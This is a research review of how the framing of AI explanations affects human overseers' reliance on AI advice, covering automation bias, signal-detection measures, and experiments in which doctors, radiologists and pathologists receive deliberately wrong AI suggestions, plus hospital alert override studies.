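# How the framing of AI explanations changes what human overseers accept and what errors they catch

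## What reliance on AI advice is and how it is measured

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A coding assistant proposes a change, and a programmer decides whether to accept it. The overseer is the person who must accept, change or reject such advice before it takes effect. An overseer is a useful safeguard only to the extent that they stop wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice.

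AI systems usually present their advice with highlighted words, a percentage, a paragraph of reasons or a list of sources. This report uses "explanation" broadly to mean anything that appears with the advice to show why the system gave it or how far to believe it. Framing is how a system presents its advice and the reasons for it, including whether it gives one side or both, expresses confidence or doubt, and offers a verdict or evidence. For example, a screen that shows "malignant" above three supporting features frames a skin lesion differently from a screen that also lists a feature typical of a harmless mole. The harmless feature is counterevidence, which is a fact or argument against the AI's own advice.

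Reliance means acting on the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. A person with little faith in a tool may still follow it to save time, so researchers measure reliance by what people do. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, adds to the definition that the overseer must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all advice will accept all the right advice, but without having distinguished it from the wrong advice.

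An override of wrong advice is corrective only if the overseer also chooses the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but with four options an overseer can sense the error and still choose another wrong answer.

### Automation bias

The worry that people will follow wrong advice from machines is older than modern AI. In 1992, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated cockpit with an engine on fire. An automated checklist wrongly called for shutting down the other engine, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, although the instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. In 1998, Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

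They described two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong cue, as the pilots did. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, an aircraft drifts off its altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot misses the change even though the altimeter clearly shows it. Both kinds require that contrary evidence was available, so a pilot who follows a faulty instruction with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but has not shown bias.

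*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias by what the overseer does with contrary evidence. In the weak form, the overseer never looks at it. In the strong form, the overseer has seen it, or has already reached a different answer, but follows the system anyway.

Their example of the weak form is a study of 120 final-year medical students who wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Their example of the strong form is a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own figure with a contradictory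 one from the AI. Of those changes, 29 improved the estimate and 38 made a correct estimate wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in an AI is well placed depends on how reliable the system actually is, whatever the overseer's self-confidence. This is their answer to the objection that an expert who feels unsure, and knows the AI is good, may reasonably defer to it without being biased. They give the example of a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with irregular income. His uncertainty doesn't excuse deferring to a scoring system that he knows is based on few such applicants. They also cite a trust game in which some players had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate. Of these players, 6% in the control group chose to cooperate with the partner, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it.

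The loan officer is a convincing case, more so than the pathologists, because he knows something specific that counts against the system. Even sensible deference to a good adviser sometimes leads to error, so the test is whether deference causes more errors than it prevents over many cases, and chance could easily produce a margin of 38 against 29.

Still, the distinction matters for the design of explanations, because overseers who never look at the evidence need a prompt to check it, while those who look and then defer to the AI need a reason to give their own reading more weight. A fluent argument for the AI's answer encourages this second group to give their own reading less weight.

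### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An overseer accepts or rejects each answer. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 90% and 75%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
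| Accepts wrong advice (overreliance) | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rejects wrong advice (corrective override) | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 77 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.55 | −0.98 |

Judged by correct decisions alone, the explanations are a success. Judged by errors caught, they are a failure, because the overseer now stops 5 of the AI's 20 errors and used to stop 8. (An overseer who accepted everything unread would beat both, with 80 correct decisions and no errors caught.)

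The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick a faint signal out of noise. It separates two things that a single accuracy score runs together. Discrimination is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The acceptance threshold is how readily the person accepts advice of any kind. The formulas are:

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

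c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, and a negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice. Without explanations, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and c is −(0.84 + 0.25)/2 = −0.55. With explanations, d′ is 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61 and c is −(1.28 + 0.67)/2 = −0.98.

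The formulas assume that each piece of advice looks more or less sound to the overseer. Ratings of right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves, with right advice looking sounder on average, and d′ is the distance between their centres. The overseer accepts any advice that looks sounder than some threshold. In the example, the explanations moved the threshold a long way but barely moved the curves.

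Whether such a change does harm depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is. The overseer's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, so overall accuracy improves only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. With an AI that is right half the time, the same change would cut correct decisions from 60 to 57.5 in 100. Even with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the explanations did harm if accepting wrong advice is more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

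*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for the best threshold. It treats the error as the thing to detect. The overseer should object once the signs of error are β* times likelier with wrong advice than with right advice, where

β* = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of leaving right advice alone + cost of rejecting it) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)]

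For the AI in the example, with equal stakes on both sides, β* is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so the overseer should object only when there are strong signs of an error. If errors matter four times as much, β* falls to 1. Overreliance then means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. With equal stakes and discrimination as poor as 0.6, the overseer would score best by accepting nearly everything.

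In small studies, a participant may accept every wrong answer, and z is infinite at a rate of 100%. The usual correction adds a half to the number accepted and one to the total, so someone who accepts four out of four gets a rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%.

### What explanations did in experiments

The example follows a pattern that Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in an experiment with 1,626 users (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). Earlier studies had attributed better decisions to explanations, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would raise their score. (In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI 87%.) Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Two tasks asked whether a beer or book review was positive or negative, and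 the AI was right on 84% of these. The third used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the AI was right on 65%.

Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words in the reviews and as short written arguments in the LSAT questions. One version supported only the AI's first choice, another supported its first and second choices, and an adaptive version added the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low.

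In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI help did better than either the AI or unaided people, but explanations did not measurably improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's first choice. On both beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the first choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall results. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

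The exception was book reviews, where the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. Adaptive explanations lowered agreement with the AI when the AI's confidence was low, but not by enough to improve the final decisions. On beer reviews, 70% of people called the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations from a human expert, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence, but their decisions were no better.

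In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the LSAT data with a different measure. They object to calling every accepted error overreliance, because this leads to a contradiction, which the worked example also shows. An overseer who scores 72 when the AI scores 80 has apparently relied on it too little, but has also accepted 12 of its 20 errors, which looks like relying on it too much.

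Their alternative defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows which answer is more likely to be right in each case. They split the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. On the LSAT questions, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this caused very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI in the wrong cases. By this measure, an explanation that only made people accept the AI's answer less often would have barely improved their performance.

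Explanations have since become far more fluent, but the pattern has changed less than one might expect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars but were not dealers. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave a verdict on each car based on its photographs and specifications, and three car experts decided the correct answers. The AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a short text giving its reasons.

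The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Final decisions improved somewhat, as they must when people agree more with an AI that is usually right. With these rates, the formulas above give a d′ of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, and thresholds of −0.39 and −0.49.

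The rise in d′ is too small to support a conclusion. Only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool came with wrong advice, and a direct test found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest gain in discrimination. Still, the result is more favorable to explanations than the 2021 result, because it shows no clear loss of caught errors.

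A second change to the screen was more harmful. Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. When these two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them overrode wrong advice in 25.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only the combined verdict. The agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because both verdicts came from the same model and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had no effect, although the conflict might have given participants a reason to doubt the advice.

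Between the screen with the least information and the screen with the most, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and corrective overrides fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People would have produced nearly the same changes by simply agreeing more often with all advice. Even with the most information, they made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, a smaller share than the AI would have achieved alone.

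The threshold can move without a reliable change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. The threshold in their study is the amount of evidence a person wants before saying that the theme is present, which differs from readiness to accept advice. A recommendation from a simulated AI lowered it by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no stricter. Because the explanation and the signs of uncertainty were shown together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

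### Underreliance as the commoner failure

A good deal of evidence suggests that people underrely on AI advice more often than they overrely on it. Underreliance means rejecting or missing advice that is correct. One form is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a program after seeing it make mistakes. Hospital staff who stop reading warnings because most are needless (alert fatigue) will also miss some correct advice.

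Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on topics from skin cancer to deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched in only 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The formulas above give a d′ of about 0.43 and a threshold of about +0.63, which means people leaned clearly towards rejecting the AI's advice.

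The plus sign is compatible with the negative threshold in the car experiment because the two studies count different cases. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person first gave a different answer from the AI, while the car experiment also counts those in which the person would have given the same answer unprompted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when person and AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. People can thus let many AI errors through because they would have made the same ones, yet be slow to change their minds when they disagree with the AI.

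Counted by disagreements, underreliance wins by a wide margin in these data. Out of 100 decisions, people clung to a wrong answer against right advice in about 14, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in fewer than 3. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since an AI that is usually right offers more chances to reject good advice than to swallow bad. Four of the ten sets also included explanations, in 16 variants, and these brought no clear overall change in either discrimination or threshold. (Half of those variants come from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, so this is only partly fresh evidence.)

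Berger and colleagues propose having the human and the AI answer separately, and calling in a second person when their answers differ. This gave more correct decisions in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it stopped fewer of the AI's errors. In disputed cases, the second person rejected wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly.

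Skilled people with something to win also lean towards underreliance, though more mildly. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with AI partners. The players answered first, then saw the AI suggestions with confidence scores and reasons. They missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from a right suggestion, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7% of cases. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of a team's two AI partners repeated the team's own wrong answer. In a different part of the game, where teams chose whether to let an AI answer on its own, the same teams leaned towards overreliance, silencing the AI too late more often than too early.

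Most research on automation bias isn't designed to show whether people have become worse at telling right advice from wrong or are simply accepting more advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single study. The most common measure was agreement with wrong advice. Taken alone, this measure can't separate the two explanations because it rises in either case, and it leaves out the right advice that people reject. The review also excluded conference papers, including the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

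Within those limits, its conclusion agrees with the experiments above. Explanations may make a system more acceptable, but they often do not improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very complex and very simple explanations can both strengthen misplaced trust. Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants accepted advice that fit their existing beliefs and doubted the rest, which is confirmation bias.

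Romeo and Conti see more promise in the effort people put into checking AI advice. In a hiring study they reviewed, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly chose better candidates. Telling participants the AI might be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. How much people check also depends on how much effort it takes.

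## Doctors given wrong AI advice

Doctors should be better placed than most overseers to catch an AI's mistakes, because they have years of training and the patient's file often contains facts that contradict a wrong suggestion. Since 2021, several research teams have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

### A trial with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026, *NEJM AI*) reports a trial conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of them, chosen at random, were given the suggestions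 unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

One case described a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that grew worse as the day went on. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The suggestion cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, but *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) points out that the physicians had not been given one.

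The invented test could have made physicians more or less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Those who looked for the electromyogram in the file would have found none, which is a strong sign of bad advice, while those who read only the argument would have seen a diagnosis supported by a test result.

Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with sound suggestions and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

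These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each of the other three, and physicians given the errors made a correct first diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. Some physicians never read the advice, so the 62% is not an override rate. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the wrong suggestions was presumably larger than the averages show.

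Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. As Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or just as well. No group worked without AI either, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from correct suggestions helping the comparison group. With only two groups, the trial also cannot show whether the invented electromyogram made the ALS diagnosis more persuasive than it would have been on its own.

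A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that trained physicians had room to improve. Seventy-two of them worked on six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating acted as a second opinion, so the physicians had new evidence as well as a new framing. They could also have improved by trusting all the advice less, since half of it was wrong.

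### Earlier experiments with medical images

In a 2023 American experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure with and without AI predictions. According to Bihorac, the clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided.

Some clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, but this recovered little of the loss. This may be because highlighting an area doesn't show whether the model's interpretation of it is correct. A clinician who sees the lower left lung marked still has to decide what is wrong with it.

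The loss was much larger in another 2023 experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build confidence in the product, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

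Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Like those from the Pakistani trial, these figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no AI, so they probably overstate how much wrong advice lowers accuracy.

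In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, and wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Of the 138 radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 28% gave the right one both times. Among the 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the figures were 42% and 17%. The rest in each group were right once and wrong once.

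The researchers call those who failed both times "susceptible", but nothing they measured about the physicians predicted who would be in this group. Chance may be the reason. The radiologists were right on about half of the X-rays with wrong advice. If each had an even chance of being right on each X-ray, a quarter would have failed twice and a quarter would have succeeded twice, which is close to what happened. The data therefore fit the explanation that wrong advice misleads most radiologists some of the time at least as well as the explanation that a distinct group is susceptible. If a hospital used such a short test to screen out susceptible radiologists, the results would mostly reflect luck.

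### Whether doctors look at the explanation

People who defend explanations as a safeguard usually assume that a doctor who sees a dangerous recommendation will read the reasons, notice a flaw in them or find nothing that would justify the advice, and reject it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors pay more attention to the reasons when the advice is dangerous.

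Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

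Every recommendation came with four explanations: the AI's estimate of how much better its dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the patient data that had counted most, and the most influential cases in the training data.

The doctors looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on an explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but this difference was not statistically significant in the study of 19 people.

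The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but extra attention to the explanations did not clearly account for this. Their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and only 0.04 away from the safe ones. For fluid, the two distances were about the same. Most likely, the doctors recognized extreme doses from their own knowledge.

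The four explanations for each patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so they could hardly have helped doctors tell which it was. Doctors who gave them little attention may therefore have missed nothing helpful. The doctors still rated them as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the ratings were unrelated to how much the doctors had looked at the explanations.

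An earlier experiment by the same team, with 86 intensive-care doctors, found that a plain explanation did not add to the AI's influence either. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' doses with and without advice. The AI's recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour, and adding a list of the patient data behind it made the shift 85. Several doctors remarked that the listed data made no physiological sense as reasons. The result may not apply to paragraphs written by modern language models, which are far more persuasive than such a list. The experiment also had no agreed right doses, so it can't show whether the list helped doctors tell good advice from bad.

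### Patient outcomes that contradict the AI

In the experiments above, doctors needed clinical judgment to recognize the counterevidence. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) took a much simpler approach in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* and told doctors whether each patient had recovered.

Two experiments involved a total of 223 people who said they were doctors, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients who had an imaginary disease and could be given an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

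Patients' labels made no difference to their recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both types. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
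| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

After 60 outcomes that provided evidence against the AI's label, the average participant still believed that the two types of patient differed when they did not. Participants whose drug was useless also believed that it worked.

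The error in the label was hard to see. In the first experiment, the average participant treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so had only three untreated ones to compare them with. The drug worked, and participants gave it more often to "highly sensitive" patients, so at the average treatment rates about 65% of them would recover, compared with 48% of the others. To anyone who looked only at recoveries, the label would have seemed correct, but the difference came from participants' own treatment choices. To find the error, they had to compare treated patients of one type with treated patients of the other, and the screen did not show this comparison.

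The results of the second experiment are harder to excuse on these grounds. Patients recovered at the same rate under both labels, whether or not the participant treated them. The average participant left 19 of the "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would recover anyway.

The doctors arguably behaved sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, the label was their only information about a new patient, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. But these reasons justify the decisions to treat better than they justify the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing all the outcomes.

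The experiments also can't show that the AI's authority was responsible, because no group received labels from another source. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers. In the first experiment, which measured attitudes to AI, those attitudes had no detectable effect on how participants gave the drug. People may have trouble unlearning labels, whoever supplies them. Displaying a comparison of recovery rates for treated patients of each type might have helped, but Vinas and colleagues did not test this.

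### Moving part of the way towards the AI's number

Some AI advice is a number, which an overseer can accept in part. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. This share matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a real detection program, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

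Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. By this measure, the experts changed 38 correct estimates to wrong ones, or 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. However, no group repeated the task without AI, and estimates of this kind are known to vary widely between experts, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

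The researchers also measured how far the AI's number pulled the experts' estimates. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means an expert ignored the AI's advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model based on this idea, the AI's number counted almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

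Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring bias, but giving the AI's estimate a large weight is not in itself a mistake. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually beats either one, and the experts' estimates became more accurate overall with the AI. Harm comes from giving a bad estimate as much weight as a good one, and a single average weight can't show whether the experts did so.

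Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they followed its wrong advice, but wrong advice did not overturn more of their correct judgments. Experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an overseer's confidence in an assisted decision may partly reflect the AI's influence.

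### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments used simulated tools or altered suggestions, with far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Wrong advice made up half of the suggestions for the exposed group in Pakistan, 30% of those in the main part of the mammogram experiment and a quarter of those on chest X-rays. The number of misreadings depends heavily on this error rate. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced mammogram readers by 60 percentage points, so these readers would lose 18 correct readings in every 100 if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but only about one if 2% were.

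That calculation assumes that doctors are as likely to follow wrong advice when it is rare as when it is common. They may be more likely to follow it when it is rare, because a doctor who sees a mistake in every third case may become wary, while one who has seen hundreds of sound suggestions has little reason to check the next. The error rates also stayed fixed in these studies, whereas in an experiment on recorded heart sounds the AI grew steadily less reliable.

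The benefits of a real tool in routine use can outweigh the harm. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support.

But readers can do well on average and still miss the AI's mistakes. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Experiments that plant wrong diagnoses don't measure these errors of omission.

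Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice may explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a written diagnosis requires redoing much of the reasoning. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has yet tested whether the effort of checking explains why physicians with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Poor prompting or rejection of good suggestions could also explain it.

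No patient was at risk in any of the experiments with wrong advice, and no doctor faced a malpractice claim for following or rejecting it. Some participants may therefore have checked the advice less carefully than they would at work. They also had fewer ways to check it than on a real ward, where a doctor who doubted the ALS diagnosis could have examined the woman again, called a neurologist, or asked to see the electromyogram.

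## Hospital alerts and why people stop reading them

The doctors in the experiments above often followed advice they should have rejected, but doctors reject nearly all the advice that pops up in hospital record systems. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023 and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Most prescribing alerts follow fixed rules and involve no machine learning, but they show how people respond to a computer's warnings over years of real work.

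### How the alerts work

A prescribing alert compares a new order with the patient's record. The Alabama system issues an allergy alert if the drug is on the patient's allergy list, is in the same class as a listed drug, or is in a wider group that might cause a similar reaction. The order then pauses until the prescriber accepts the alert or overrides it and picks a reason. Other alerts check doses, kidney function and interactions between drugs. Reminders about overdue care, such as a vaccine, usually appear when a clinician opens the patient's chart.

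To produce deterioration alerts, a program predicts a patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and notifies staff when the risk score crosses a threshold. These alerts can be interruptive, meaning the clinician must respond before continuing, or passive, such as a coloured icon beside the patient's name.

The rules that trigger alerts are often crude. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had taken it after the allergy was recorded. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-consultation prompt that relied on old diagnoses such as depression, regardless of why the patient was in hospital.

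### How many overrides are mistakes

A high override rate may mean that staff have stopped reading the alerts, or that they read them and rightly disagree. Research on alert fatigue has mostly failed to separate the two. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, as the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

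*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. These rates depend heavily on the type of alert. In one American study of outpatient care, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 92% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

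Ray and colleagues argue that this pattern does not look like fatigue, because tired clinicians would dismiss all types of alerts at similar rates. The clinicians may instead have underestimated interactions, or the alerts may have described the interactions badly. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) assessed both the alerts and how doctors responded to them. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 were relevant to the patient. The doctors responded appropriately in 92.4% of all cases, but they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

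A doctor who ignored every alert would have scored about 93%, so the 92.4% is less impressive than it looks. But these doctors did respond to relevance, acting on 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones. The formulas from the worked example give a d′ of at least 1.7 and a threshold of about +1, which means the doctors distinguished relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well but were very reluctant to accept any alert. These figures are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about which responses were appropriate.

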